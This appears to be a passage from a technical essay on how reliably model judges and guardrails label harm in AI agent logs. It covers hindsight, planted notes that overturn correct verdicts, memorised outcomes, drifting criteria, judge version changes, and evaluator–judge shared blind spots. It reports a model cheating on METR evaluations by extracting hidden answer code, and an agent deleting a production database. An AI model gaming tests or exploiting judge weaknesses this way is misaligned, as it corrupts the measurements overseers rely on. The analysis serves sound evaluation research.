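*DreamGuard* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) presents a guardrail that estimates both the danger of the next action and the danger building up over a run. Most of the benchmarks they used labeled only whole runs as safe or unsafe, so Lin and colleagues had to find the first hazardous step, the earliest proposed action that would cause concrete harm if it ran. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 suggested labels, and two people then reviewed each run independently, using the log and the consequences of the actions. A step that merely looked suspicious did not count. If it was unclear from the log which step was first, they left the run out of their timing results.

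The reviewers chose the same step in 80% to 88% of cases, depending on the benchmark, and came within one step of each other in 90% to 95%. That is good agreement for such a precise question, but both reviewers knew the consequences, so hindsight could have led them to the same wrong step.

A fourth benchmark, SafetyDrift, came with its own step labels, and Lin and colleagues used it to train the guardrail. They gave the hazardous step a target of 1 and also gave credit to up to three steps before it. If the first hazardous step is number *h*, the target for an earlier step *t* is

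$$y_t = \exp\!\left(-\frac{h-t-1}{1.5}\right), \qquad 1 \le h-t \le 3.$$

The step just before the hazard therefore gets a target of 1, the one before that gets 0.51, and the third step back gets 0.26. In one illustration, an agent finds an internal file, moves it to a workspace folder and creates a public link to it. If the public link is the first hazardous step, moving the file gets a target of 1 and finding it gets 0.51. If the agent had stopped after moving the file, both steps would have received 0.

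Labeling identical actions differently makes sense for training a forecaster, because over many runs the average target for moving such a file reflects how often a hazard followed and how soon. The same numbers would make poor labels for judging decisions, since looking up an internal file isn't half as reckless as publishing it. The label for the hazardous step is closer to an outcome label, because it records whether that action would cause harm.

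DreamGuard intervened before the first hazardous step in 96% of unsafe SafetyDrift runs and raised false alarms on about 4% of safe ones. The early-warning rate can mislead without the false-alarm rate, because it counts any intervention before the hazard in an unsafe run, even if the guardrail was reacting to something harmless. On another benchmark, DreamGuard without its memory of the run intervened early in 62% of unsafe runs, compared with 35% for the full system, but it also stopped 74% of safe runs.

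The companion-chat simulation described earlier, from *Long-Term Simulation Exposes Cognitive-Developmental Risks in AI Companions*, revises its scores in hindsight. When any day scores 0 or 1, the judge, GPT-4.1, searches the preceding days for the earliest reply that started the harmful course and for later replies that made it worse. Each day it marks as a possible cause loses one point, at most once, and no score can fall below zero. Days already scored as high risk stay the same.

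In the paper's example, an AI companion goes along with a child's hostile remark on day 2 and gives openly harmful advice on day 5. The judge can then mark day 2 as the origin, which would lower an original score of 3 for that day to 2.

The revised score mixes a grade for the reply with a claim about what the reply later caused, so it is neither an outcome label nor a decision label. The judge infers that claim from a single simulated history, which depends heavily on chance. At the end of each day, the simulation chooses one of three storylines. Half the time the user's simulated psychological state sets how strongly each storyline attracts the user, and half the time a random draw does.

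To check the judge, three experts scored 100 episodes without seeing its scores. Agreement was fairly high, with a weighted kappa of 0.79, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. But agreement on a day's score doesn't show that an earlier day caused it. A better test of the revisions would restart the simulation from day 2 many times, with the original reply in half the runs and a safer reply in the other half. If high-risk days were equally common in both halves, the judge would have been wrong to deduct the point. The developer could also keep the original score and record the suspected cause separately.

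### Reports and earlier verdicts in the prompt

An incident report often mixes facts with conclusions. It may include the fact that a regulator requested some consent forms, which is useful for an outcome label, and also the conclusion that the agent acted recklessly, which the judge is supposed to assess.

Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded but Not Immune*, tested how such a conclusion affects judges that can investigate for themselves. The judges had the agent's full trajectory and tools for running code, querying databases or inspecting files. Each judge first assessed a run three times without a note, and the majority result became its verdict. It then assessed the run three more times with a note contradicting that verdict. According to the note, a domain expert had already reviewed the trajectory and confidently determined that the agent had met, or had failed to meet,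 the requirements.

Brown and colleagues tested four judges on five sets of tasks. False notes overturned up to 40% of a judge's correct verdicts, and every judge reversed some correct verdicts on every set. In one case, an agent had to move 200 rows into a new database. The judge confirmed that all 200 had arrived, then deferred to an expert's false note and failed the run. Even a hedged remark from someone who admitted only skimming the run overturned about one in ten correct verdicts.

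To see why, Brown and colleagues had a panel of three models compare each judge's work with and without the note. For the two Claude judges, the panel attributed 67% and 75% of the harmful changes to over-trust, meaning that the judge investigated properly, reached the right conclusion and then reversed it to match the note. The two open-weight judges more often invented evidence or stopped looking too soon. The Claude judges also changed their verdicts slightly more often when they had investigated longer. This may be because difficult cases take longer, but the finding gives little reason to expect that more investigation would solve the problem.

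On four of the five sets of tasks, notes claiming failure overturned more correct verdicts than notes claiming success, so a report that assumes the agent was at fault is particularly risky. In a separate test with Claude Sonnet 4.6, confident claims had more effect than tentative ones, and claims from a domain expert had more effect than those from an earlier model judge. Asking the judge to check for a problem had much less effect than saying the problem was there. A note that named a source but gave no conclusion had about the same effect as irrelevant text of the same length.

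This suggests a way to use an incident report safely. The developer can give the report's facts, but not its opinions about the agent, to the judge that decides whether harm occurred. For the judge that labels the agent's decision, the developer can turn the report's lesson into a neutral question about every deletion, as with human reviewers.

Telling the judge to ignore earlier verdicts helps, but it can also keep accurate notes from correcting the judge's mistakes. Each note contradicted the judge's verdict, so it was accurate whenever the judge had been wrong. The table shows how often false notes made correct verdicts wrong, and how often accurate notes corrected wrong ones, for Sonnet 4.6 on all five sets.

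| Precaution | Correct verdicts spoiled | Wrong verdicts fixed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18% | 30% |
| One line telling the judge not to rely on earlier verdicts | 5% | 12% |
| Guidance drawn from the judge's past runs | 8% | 13% |
| Checklist requiring evidence for each criterion | 16% | 19% |
| Second model pass that can overturn unsupported failures | 16% | 29% |

The one-line warning worked best against false notes, but it also removed more than half of the corrections. Brown and colleagues wrote the warning knowing what kind of note it was meant to counter, so a warning may do worse against an influence the developer hasn't anticipated.

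Whether a note improves accuracy depends on how often it is right. Suppose a judge is correct 90% of the time on its own, changes its verdict at the rates in the first row, and is unaffected by notes that agree with it. A note that is right with probability *c* then does as much good as harm when

$$0.10 \times 0.30\,c = 0.90 \times 0.18\,(1-c), \qquad c \approx 0.84.$$

The note would have to be right more than 84% of the time to help. But even an accurate note can bias the check if it comes from the evaluator being tested. Suppose that evaluator cleared 100 harmful runs that the judge would have caught on its own. If seeing the evaluator's verdicts changed 18% of the judge's verdicts on those runs, the evaluator's score would leave out 18 of its mistakes.

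### Knowledge in the judge's weights

A judge may already know the outcome even if the developer hides the end of the log. News outlets reported on the coding agent that erased PocketOS's production database in April 2026. A model trained on later text might recognize the company from the first lines of the log and know that it was about to lose its backups.

Later information can affect the evaluator under test as well as the judge. In a backtest, a developer runs an evaluator on old cases to see how well it would have predicted the outcomes. If the evaluator's training data included those outcomes, its answers are partly based on them, and the developer can't treat the answers as ex ante harm predictions. Predictions recorded and fixed before the event don't have this problem.

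An evaluator that has memorized even a few outcomes can score noticeably better. Suppose harm occurs in 20% of cases and an evaluator answers 20% every time. Its Brier score is 0.16. If it has memorized the result in one case out of ten and answers those with 0% or 100%, its score falls to 0.144, a 10% improvement. That is about the gap between GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro in the FutureSearch test described earlier. FutureSearch reduced this risk by writing questions about events that had not happened yet.

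Telling a model to ignore what it remembers probably won't fully solve the problem. The warning in Brown and colleagues' test referred to something the judge could see in its prompt, and it still didn't remove the effect. Fischhoff's students likewise could not set aside an outcome they had just read, even when he asked them to. A memory may influence an answer without appearing in the model's reasoning, so neither the model nor the developer can easily tell what to disregard. Brown and colleagues also cite a 2025 paper in which models' stored beliefs overrode documents they had retrieved.

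Changing the names of companies and people makes a case harder for the judge to recognize, but an unusual sequence of events can still identify it. A developer can check for leakage by giving the judge the first part of the log and asking what happened next. A detailed, correct answer that the log doesn't support suggests that the judge has memorized the case. A vague answer is weaker evidence that it hasn't, because information the judge can't reproduce when asked may still influence its verdict.

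Another check compares a newer model with an older one on events from before and after the newer model's training cutoff. The older model's training must end before any of the events. If the newer model is only slightly better than the older one on events after the cutoff but far better on events before it, memory is a likely explanation. The comparison needs the older model because one period may have been easier to predict than the other.

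A model whose training ended before the event is the safest judge for a decision label, but it may be less capable than the newer models that the developer waited for. This conflict is weaker for an outcome label, because accurate knowledge of what happened is an advantage. Most agent logs are private, so outside models will not have seen them, but the developer's own models may have if they were trained on old logs and incident reports. A Scientist AI Predictor trained on later observations would also need new cases for its next test.

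A newer model may also have learned something that nobody knew when the agent acted, such as that a popular software package contained malicious code. It could then judge the agent too harshly for installing that package, even if it doesn't recognize the case. The developer can reduce this risk by telling the judge when the agent acted and what was publicly known then, though the judge may not apply this information consistently.

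### Prefix review

In prefix review, the judge sees the record only up to the action it is judging. For the database command, the log should end after the agent proposes the deletion and before the system responds. The judge should see everything the agent had, including its instructions, tool descriptions and the results of its earlier commands.

Other material can reveal the outcome even after the log is cut. *DENSE* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) withholds final rewards, hidden tests and their results, reference answers and human correctness labels from the models that review its runs. A developer checking for harm should also remove incident numbers, revealing file names and summaries written after the run. A judge with tools needs a copy of the environment from before the action, because a search of today's company email would turn up the regulator's letter. The developer should also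 turn off web search or limit it to pages archived before the action.

The point where a log stops can also be a clue to the outcome, so the sample should include logs cut off before ordinary actions and before risky actions that ended well, as it should for human reviewers.

Prefix review takes more computation than reading a run once. To judge each action in a 17-action run separately, the judge has to process 1 + 2 + … + 17 = 153 actions, compared with 17 for one reading of the whole run. The developer can reduce this by reusing the model's earlier computation and skipping actions that obviously can't cause harm.

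The loss in quality depends on the task. In the *DENSE* experiments, a model reviewed an agent's first attempt at a computing task, and the agent used the feedback to try again from the start. One reviewer judged each action without seeing its result or anything later, while another read the whole run.

| Agent | First attempt | Second attempt, prefix feedback | Second attempt, whole-run feedback |
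|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 44.6% | 42.7% | 44.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 51.4% | 65.4% | 62.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 68.5% | 73.0% | 73.0% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 39.3% | 46.8% | 47.9% |

Neither kind of feedback was consistently better. The largest difference, for DeepSeek V4 Pro, was eight successful attempts out of 243. The comparison measures whether the feedback was useful, not whether the judgments were correct, but it suggests that later events can be hidden without making a review much less informative. The household experiment by Liu, Zhu and colleagues found a clearer advantage for showing the judge the whole run, at least when the judge assessed each action's contribution.

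Prefix review also removes evidence about what the agent could have learned before acting. Suppose the agent deletes the table, then lists the backups and finds none. The agent could have checked for backups before the deletion, so the result bears on whether the decision was careless. The developer can tell the judge what that check would have shown, but if the lack of backups is the only fact added, the judge can guess what went wrong. It is better to supply the same kinds of facts for every deletion, such as the available backups, the table's owner and the company's rules on keeping records.

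Model judges have one practical advantage over human reviewers, since a developer can start a fresh copy with no memory of the previous review. Two copies can replace the two human panels, one for each label, and a third can relabel the decision with everything visible. When the two decision labels differ, a person can check whether the later material revealed something the agent could have found out, which is a reason to correct the label, or only how the action turned out.

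## When the standard of harm changes between the two judgments

Two reviews of the same trajectory can also disagree because the reviewers apply different standards of harm. Suppose the deleted table held only duplicates of the consent forms, so nobody lost anything. When the evaluator gave its 3% estimate, the company defined harm as irreversible loss, so the deletion was harmless. A year later, the company decided that deleting personal records without written approval was harmful in itself. A judge applying the new rule would label the same deletion harmful, although the evaluator had estimated only the chance of an irreversible loss.

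A label can change because of new facts, such as the regulator's letter, or because a better judge notices something the first one missed. Either can expose an error in the old prediction, since both concern the event the evaluator was predicting. A new standard replaces that event with another one. If the new standard only adds to the old, then

$$P(H_{\text{new}}) = P(H_{\text{old}}) + P(H_{\text{new}} \text{ and not } H_{\text{old}}).$$

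Suppose 3% of commands cause harm under the old rule and another 5% count as harmful only under the new one. An evaluator that correctly estimated 3% under the old rule will appear to have underestimated an 8% risk, but the entire gap comes from the change in the rule.

### One set of runs under three rules

A developer who rewrites a rule knows that it has changed, but the change can still have a very large effect, as it did when METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June. METR wanted to estimate the model's 50% time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. But the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same agent software. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected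 answer.

| How METR counts the cheating runs | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures (its standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | over 270 hours | none given |

The model did the same things in all three rows. Counting cheating as failure measures which tasks the model can complete within the rules, while counting cheating as success measures which tasks it can pass by any means. Excluding the cheating runs removes all the data for several of the most informative long tasks, which is why the second interval is so wide. METR doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

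Someone who had predicted 12 hours would have been almost exactly right under the standard rule and off by a factor of more than 20 under the most generous one. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*, the model was roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos under the standard rule. METR had used this rule before, so readers know it did not choose the rule to suit this result. A developer can give readers the same assurance by storing the rule for borderline cases with the frozen prediction.

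### Criteria drift

Standards also change without anyone deciding to change them. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, called this "criteria drift" after watching nine industry practitioners use EvalGen. The practitioners graded a language model's attempts to extract the names of people, companies and other entities from tweets, and the tool used their grades to select automatic checks. They needed criteria before they could grade, but they also discovered their criteria by grading.

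Five of the nine reviewers wanted to add criteria when they saw a new type of bad output, and the same five also reinterpreted existing criteria. For instance, two of them had a rule that extracted entities should be proper nouns, and at first they failed any output with even one exception. After seeing how often the model included one, they wanted to require only that most of the entities be proper nouns. One of the two also gave bad grades to two outputs that seemed acceptable, to stay consistent with earlier grades, so a reviewer who grades consistently may be applying a standard they no longer believe in.

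Someone who labels a thousand agent logs could drift in the same way. On Monday the reviewer counts every unapproved deletion as harm. By Friday, after seeing how often agents make them, the reviewer counts only the irreversible ones. The written instructions haven't changed, but the labels from the two days aren't comparable. If the reviewer reads the logs in date order, newer evaluators will seem to overestimate harm more than older ones. Shuffling the logs avoids this false trend, but the labels will still be inconsistent.

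Shankar and colleagues doubt that criteria would settle if people had more time, because participants adapted them to the outputs they happened to see. They compare this to courts, where new cases keep raising questions that earlier rulings left open. Their study was small and used a single task, so it is good evidence that drift happens but doesn't show how large it usually is.

*Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues, 2026) later found drift in other fields. Experts, lay users and five language models wrote criteria for answers about nutrition and math teaching, first from the prompt alone and then after reading an answer. The criteria changed between the two stages. They also became more alike, because everyone began writing criteria about features in the answer. The experts reacted to its errors and the lay users to its gaps, but the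 models reacted to neither. Szymanski and colleagues warn that criteria written by models may therefore fit a flawed answer too closely. For the same reason, two judges who develop their standards from the same logs may agree even if neither standard is good.

Teachers often revise a grading rubric partway through a pile of assignments and then regrade the earlier ones. A developer can apply the same remedy by recording the date of each change to the criteria and having reviewers relabel the logs they labeled before it.

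### When harm becomes rarer

A reviewer's standard can also depend on how common harm is among the cases under review. Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018), in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, asked 84 students to play members of an ethics board and approve or reject 240 proposed experiments. For half the students, the share of unethical proposals fell from 33% to about 4% during the session. These students became more likely to reject ambiguous proposals, such as one to give people a plant that causes itching and tell them it was a remedy for itching. The students who saw a constant share of unethical proposals did not.

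The effect was robust in simpler tasks. Students asked to judge whether dots were blue began to call purple dots blue as blue dots fell from 50% to 6% of the total. They did so even when the researchers warned them that blue dots would become rarer, asked them to be consistent, or offered $10 to each of the five most consistent students. When blue dots became more common, students' idea of blue narrowed.

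Levari and colleagues point out that such a shift makes sense for some concepts but not others. When yellow bananas are scarce, a shopper can reasonably start to call a speckled one ripe, but a police officer should not start treating jaywalking as assault because violent crime has fallen. The standard for harm should stay fixed, like the standard for assault, since whether an agent's deletion hurt someone doesn't depend on what other agents did that week.

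Such a shift could hide progress. Suppose an agent's developer reduces the number of runs with serious harm from 50 per thousand to 10, and reviewers respond by flagging another 40 per thousand for minor problems that they used to ignore. The rate of harm verdicts is still 50 per thousand. An evaluator that correctly lowered its average prediction from 5% to 1% now appears to underestimate harm by a factor of five.

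Reviewers could also drift the other way. Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021) contrast these results with many studies of visual search, where people miss a higher proportion of targets when targets are rare because they become more reluctant to call an ambiguous item a target. Looking for one harmful command in a long log resembles visual search, while deciding whether a highlighted command was harmful is closer to judging dots or proposals. The students weren't reviewing agent logs, so a developer can't assume drift in either direction.

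The way a developer selects logs can cause the same problem. In the earlier review example, 40% of the flagged runs were harmful, compared with about 1% of the sampled unflagged ones. If reviewers read the two groups separately, they may apply a different standard to each. Shuffling the groups together means reviewers judge both against the same mix of cases. Using a fresh copy of a model to judge each trajectory removes this influence, because the copy has seen no earlier cases to compare it with.

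### New versions of a judge

Model judges have a different weakness, which is that a provider can replace or retrain the model without changing its name. The clearest measurements come from Perspective API, a commercial service that scores text for toxicity. In February 2023, Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues used it to rescore about 100,000 text prompts that it had scored before September 2020 (*On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, 2023). The number rated toxic fell by nearly half, from 21,744 to 11,676. About 10,000 prompts changed from toxic to non-toxic, and only 232 changed in the other direction.

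Pozzobon and colleagues also rescored stored outputs from HELM, a benchmark that was then only about six months old and covered 37 language models. The toxicity figures of 13 models changed, and so did 24 places in the ranking. One OpenAI model moved from 35th to 23rd on the same outputs. The researchers found no announcement that explained the largest shifts they observed.

These counts can't show whether the newer service was more accurate or just more lenient. An earlier update did correct known errors. According to *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2018), the first version performed poorly on text containing words such as "gay" and "lesbian", and the fifth was more equitable. If the first version rated a harmless sentence toxic because it contained one of those words, changing the label would correct a mistake under the original definition. Showing that the later changes also corrected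 mistakes would require comparing them with reliable human labels.

A newer language model isn't necessarily a better judge either. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) ran 18 tests comparing neighboring models in two families. After correction for the number of tests, only two showed a significant change in accuracy, both between very small models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters.

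Newer judges aren't consistently stricter. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (Zhang and Yang, 2026) compared old and new versions of three open models on the same research proposals and rubric. Qwen 3.6 was more lenient than Qwen 3.5 by about a third of a standard deviation. Gemma 4 was stricter than Gemma 3 on specially selected test cases, but the difference on ordinary proposals was small enough to be due to chance. Mistral Small 3.2 gave 93% of the proposals the same score, and when it was used to pick the top 30%, 59% of the selection changed from the old version's. It still wrote specific comments about each proposal, so a developer who read only its explanations would not have noticed a problem.

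*LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) reports that all five changes of judge version altered how severely the models graded student essays, by up to 133 points on a 1,000-point scale. Agreement with human graders also changed in four of the five cases, although Sunkavalli had predicted that only severity would change.

### Separating the causes with four cells

Suppose a company reviews 1,000 old trajectories for a second time, and the number judged harmful rises from 40 to 100. Since the first review, it has replaced its judge and rewritten its rules. To find out which change contributed to the rise, it can have both judges label all 1,000 trajectories under both sets of rules.

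| Harm verdicts per 1,000 runs | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Old judge | 40 | 70 |
| New judge | 55 | 100 |

Replacing the judge alone adds 15 verdicts, and changing the rules alone adds 30. Together they add 60, which is 15 more than the sum of the separate effects. This excess is the interaction:

$$100 - 70 - 55 + 40 = 15.$$

The effect of the rule change could depend on the judge if the new rules count the exposure of personal data as harm and the old judge recognizes only obvious cases. The new judge also finds customer details buried in a command's output, but this adds verdicts only when the rules count such exposure as harm. The rule change therefore adds 30 verdicts with the old judge and 45 with the new one, so there is no single correct way to divide the 60 verdicts between the judge and the rules.

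To score the old predictions, the company needs only the column for the old rules. If the evaluator's predictions averaged 4%, they look 6 percentage points too low against the new judge's verdicts under the new rules, but only 1.5 points too low against its verdicts under the old rules, which are the ones the evaluator was given. Even that gap could come from a higher false-alarm rate in the new judge. The four cells show which change produced the extra verdicts, but not whether those verdicts are right.

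The company should also compare the verdicts run by run, because changes in opposite directions cancel out in the totals. The 15 extra verdicts under the old rules might be the net result of 25 runs that only the new judge flagged and 10 that only the old judge flagged. In that case, the 95% interval for the difference is roughly 3 to 27 verdicts per thousand, so the size of the judge's effect is quite uncertain even with a sample of 1,000, and the interaction is even harder to estimate.

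Some of the changes will also be noise, since a judge may score the same run differently on a second reading. Zhang and Yang repeated their scoring with the same versions to measure this. Depending on the model, changing versions replaced 12 to 35 percentage points more of the top 30% than a rerun did. A developer can also measure this noise by repeating each cell.

All four cells must use the same evidence. If the regulator's letter is in the file for the new judge but not for the old one, the new judge's extra information will look like better judgment. To measure the effect of the letter as well, the company would need eight cells, one for each combination of judge, rules and evidence.

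The combination of the old judge and the new rules is the easiest to lose. The archive already contains the old judge's verdicts under the old rules, but the company can't get new ones after the provider withdraws the model. During Sunkavalli's study, the provider cut off access to Claude Sonnet 4 after the model had graded the Portuguese essays but before it could grade the English ones. A company should therefore fill in the table while both judges are available, or use a model whose weights it can keep.

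Regrading the same runs under different rules can also help improve the rules. *RubricCraft* (Hasanbeig, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that writes and repairs grading criteria by comparing several attempts at the same task. In its example, a user asks for a column of totals in a spreadsheet. One agent enters formulas and another pastes in fixed numbers. Both pass the original rubric, although only the formulas will update when the data change, so the system adds a criterion that distinguishes them. Because it then regrades the same cached attempts, any change in the score must come from the revised rubric or from noise in the grader. After accepting a rubric, the system freezes it and stores a digital fingerprint so that later changes can be detected.

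The main experiment, on 321 spreadsheet tasks, did not fully follow this design, because each round of repairs used a newly generated attempt. A second version regraded frozen outputs from three models. AI reviewers audited 19 of its repairs and judged 11 improvements and 4 regressions. They also found that the benchmark's reference solution was wrong in 11 of the 19 tasks. Some of the regressions came from accepting a mistake that all three models had made. Fitting the criteria to past runs can therefore reveal missing rules, but it can also lead to common errors being accepted.

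### Anchor cases

Filling in all four cells every week is too much work. An easier way to notice drift is to keep a set of anchor cases whose labels people have already settled, and have the current judge relabel them at regular intervals. The cases and their settled labels don't change, so a lasting shift in the judge's answers means something about the judging has changed.

*Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) used anchors to decide whether a falling quality score meant that an AI product had become worse or that its judge had changed. When Li replaced one Gemini model with another as the judge, the method correctly identified the judge as the cause in 60 out of 60 trials. When Li kept the judge but gave it a stricter prompt, the method was right in 110 out of 120. The usual alternative, a significance test repeated on the most recent results, raised a false alarm in 75% of the trials where nothing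 had changed, because each repetition is another chance to cross the threshold. Li's method counts both a new model and a new prompt as changes in the judge, and the four cells can then show which of the two was responsible.

The number of anchors a developer needs depends on the kind of label. In Sunkavalli's study, twenty essays were enough to detect four of the five version changes, and detecting the smallest would have taken about 100. But those essays had detailed numerical scores, and verdicts of harm or no harm carry much less information. Suppose an update raises a judge's false-alarm rate from 0.1% to 1%, which is a serious change when harm is rare. With 20 harmless anchors, the updated judge has an 82% chance of flagging none. The developer would need about 300 to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one false alarm.

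The anchors also have to resemble the developer's ordinary cases. Zhang and Yang's selected cases exaggerated the change in Gemma. In a later comparison of GPT-5.4 with GPT-5.5, they understated the change, which was 0.45 standard deviations on the selected cases and 0.73 on ordinary proposals. Mistral's scores collapsed on research proposals but not on code reviews, so passing a test in one field doesn't make a judge reliable in another. An anchor set for agent logs should include routine deletions and borderline cases as well as famous disasters.

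Zhang and Yang propose using about 200 judge calls to check a new version of a judge before adopting it. The developer first checks whether the scores have collapsed onto a few values, in which case the new version should not be used. The developer then checks whether the order of cases has changed. If it has, the developer has to rescore the old cases or keep the old judge, because no adjustment of the old scores can recover the new order. If only the general level of the scores has moved, calibration can correct it. The exact thresholds are provisional, since Zhang and Yang settled them after seeing much of their data.

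Anchors work for human reviewers too, if the developer mixes them unmarked into each batch. When the developer deliberately changes its rules, it should add a second set of labels to the anchors and keep the first, so that it can still check whether a judge applies the old rules correctly.

### Which standard should count

The argument for using the old standard is that the evaluator was asked to make a forecast under it. If the evaluator estimated the chance of irreversible loss, a later rule about written approval doesn't affect whether the estimate was right. Keeping the old standard also prevents a developer from choosing a rule after seeing which one gives the better score, and METR's figures show how much that choice can change the score. Evaluators that expected to be scored under later rules would have a reason to predict future opinion about harm instead of the harm they were asked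 about.

One argument for using the new standard is that guardrails exist to prevent harm, and people whose personal data was exposed were harmed even if the old rules ignored it. An evaluator that perfectly predicted judgments under the old rules but missed those cases may have deserved its score without being much use. Shankar and colleagues' findings also suggest a practical difficulty with using the old standard. If reviewers were working out their criteria as they went, there may be no settled standard to return to. Sometimes people write a new rule only to make explicit what everyone already meant. The person who asked for spreadsheet totals presumably always wanted them to update, so an evaluator that accepted pasted numbers arguably misunderstood the request.

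A defender of the old standard can reply that a badly written rule is the developer's mistake, and that blaming the evaluator hides it. That seems right for measuring calibration, so the frozen predictions should be scored under the old rules, using the better judge and any new facts. But if the company has since concluded that its rules overlooked serious harm, that score is not a good reason to keep the evaluator. To decide whether to use the evaluator next year, the company should give it the new definition, collect new predictions and score them under the new rules.

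The case for using the old standard is even stronger for decision labels, because an agent can't follow a rule that nobody has adopted yet. But an agent may still have been reckless if it could have recognized the danger without the rule.

The disputed cases are those where the old wording was vague. A developer can give these trajectories to reviewers who see only the old rules and don't know the evaluator's prediction or the reason for the dispute. If nearly all the reviewers agree, the old rules probably covered the case. If they split, the case had no definite answer under the old rules when the evaluator made its prediction, so the developer should exclude it from the main score and report the number of cases excluded.

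## When the later judge shares training with the evaluator it checks

If the later judge makes the same mistakes as the evaluator, the evaluator's score can be too high even when the company keeps its old rules and hides the outcome from its reviewers. Suppose both models learned from examples in which deleting a long-unused table was always harmless. The evaluator gives the deletion a 3% chance of harm. A year later, the judge reads the log, misses the message about the consent forms just as the evaluator did, and labels the action harmless, so the company's records show a good prediction. Shared mistakes like this one make a bad evaluator look good, whereas a judge's independent mistakes, such as the earlier false alarms, can have the opposite effect.

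### How two models come to share mistakes

The judge and the evaluator share training most directly when they come from the same base model. A developer may turn one pretrained model into a cheap evaluator and a larger version of it into the judge, so that both learn from much the same text and have the same gaps. Distillation, in which one model learns from another's outputs, creates a similar link even between models from different companies. Two models may also learn from the same preference labels, which are judgments by people or models about which of two answers is better. If the labelers excused some kind of harm, both models will learn to excuse it. A developer may also train a later judge on thousands of the evaluator's old ratings, and the judge then learns the evaluator's mistakes.

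Kuai, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias*, describe how such links can give supposedly separate models the same failures. They cite evidence that a student model's writing often keeps identifiable traces of its teacher, even when the student's developer had access only to the teacher's outputs.

The judge may also be related to the agent under review. For example, Anthropic used Claude to search the transcripts of its Claude models, so the reviewer may have found the agents' reasoning more natural than an outsider would.

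A more capable judge helps if the evaluator failed because it lacked skill, for example by losing track of a long log. It helps much less if both models learned the wrong idea of what is harmful, because a more capable model may apply that idea more consistently.

### What shared misses do to measured recall

Suppose an archive contains 100 harmful trajectories. The evaluator flags 70 and misses 30, so its true recall is 70%. The judge also flags 70 and misses 30, and neither model flags anything harmless. The developer knows of only the 70 harmful trajectories that the judge flagged, so it measures the evaluator's recall on those.

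| Harmful trajectories that both miss | Evaluator's hits among the judge's 70 | Measured recall |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 57% |
| 9 (expected if misses are independent) | 49 | 70% |
| 20 | 60 | 86% |
| 30 | 70 | 100% |

The evaluator is equally good in every row. If it misses a share *m* of the harmful trajectories, the judge misses a share *b*, and both miss a share *s*, then

$$\text{measured recall} = 1 - \frac{m-s}{1-b}.$$

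As before, a larger archive would not correct the error. The Brier score is also misleading, because when both models miss a harm, the evaluator's low predicted probability of harm is scored as accurate.

A better judge limits how much shared misses can inflate measured recall, because it makes fewer misses for the evaluator to share. If it misses only 10 of the 100 and the evaluator misses all of those too, measured recall is 78%. But those 10 remain undetected, and an even better judge with the same training may miss them too.

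The judge can also share the evaluator's false alarms, and then it treats harmless commands that the evaluator blocked as correctly blocked. A judge identical to the evaluator would confirm everything the evaluator flagged and everything it passed.

Two models can miss the same cases without sharing training, because some harms are hard for any judge to find. Suppose that half of 100 harmful cases are easy and half are hard, and that each model independently misses 10% of the easy ones and 50% of the hard ones. Each model misses 30 cases, and both miss about 13 of the same ones, compared with 9 if all cases were equally hard. Measured recall would then be 76%, when true recall is 70%. Shared training can cause the same error, but using an unrelated judge would do little to correct it when the shared misses come from difficulty.

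Kuai and colleagues separate the two by estimating how hard each question is from the failures of other models. They then estimate how often two models should fail together at that difficulty and count the joint failures beyond that, giving more weight to easy questions, where a joint failure is more surprising. Among 18 models from six families, they found more joint failure than difficulty could explain. The more two models shared failures, the more one tended to over-endorse the other's answers when judging them. The correlation was about 0.5, and about 0.45 on a separate set of mathematics problems.

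### Judges that favor their students

*Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested how a judge compares models trained on its own writing with models trained on another model's. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answered 30,000 prompts. The study used each set of answers to train a separate student model from the same pretrained base. The three teachers then judged pairs of the students' answers to new questions.

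The leakage score measures how much each teacher favors its own student. Suppose teacher A's student wins 60% of comparisons with teacher B's student when A judges, but only 40% when B judges. The average is 50%, and A's figure is 20% above it. If B favors its own student equally, the score for the pair is 20%.

Li and colleagues then varied how closely the judge was related to the model that wrote the training answers. These results are for Mistral 7B models trained on answers from GPT-4o and Gemini.

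| Judge's relation to the model that wrote the training answers | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| The same model | 23.6% |
| Teacher of that model | 19.3% or 22.3% |
| Another model in the same series | 8.9% |
| A model from another series in the same family | 2.8% |

In the second row, the judge's preferences passed to the new student through an intermediate model. Reusing the original prompts gave the lower figure and using different prompts gave the higher one, so the preference did not depend on the student seeing the same prompts.

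Shared training would explain the decline in the last two rows, but the judges in the last row (GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro) were also older models whose preferences may have been noisier. Not every teacher favored its own student, either. When GPT-4o and Llama judged each other's students, the scores were close to zero for both student models.

How the student learned also mattered. Leakage was 5.2% when students learned from a teacher's choices between two answers instead of copying its answers. Shared preference labels may therefore create a weaker bias than distillation, at least in this test.

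The judges could not reliably recognize their own students' writing, so a developer can't rely on a judge to flag when it is grading its own student. A small classifier trained to tell the three students apart was right 82% of the time. In a later test, rewriting the answers to remove their style cut the leakage between the GPT and Gemini students from 17.5% to 9.0%.

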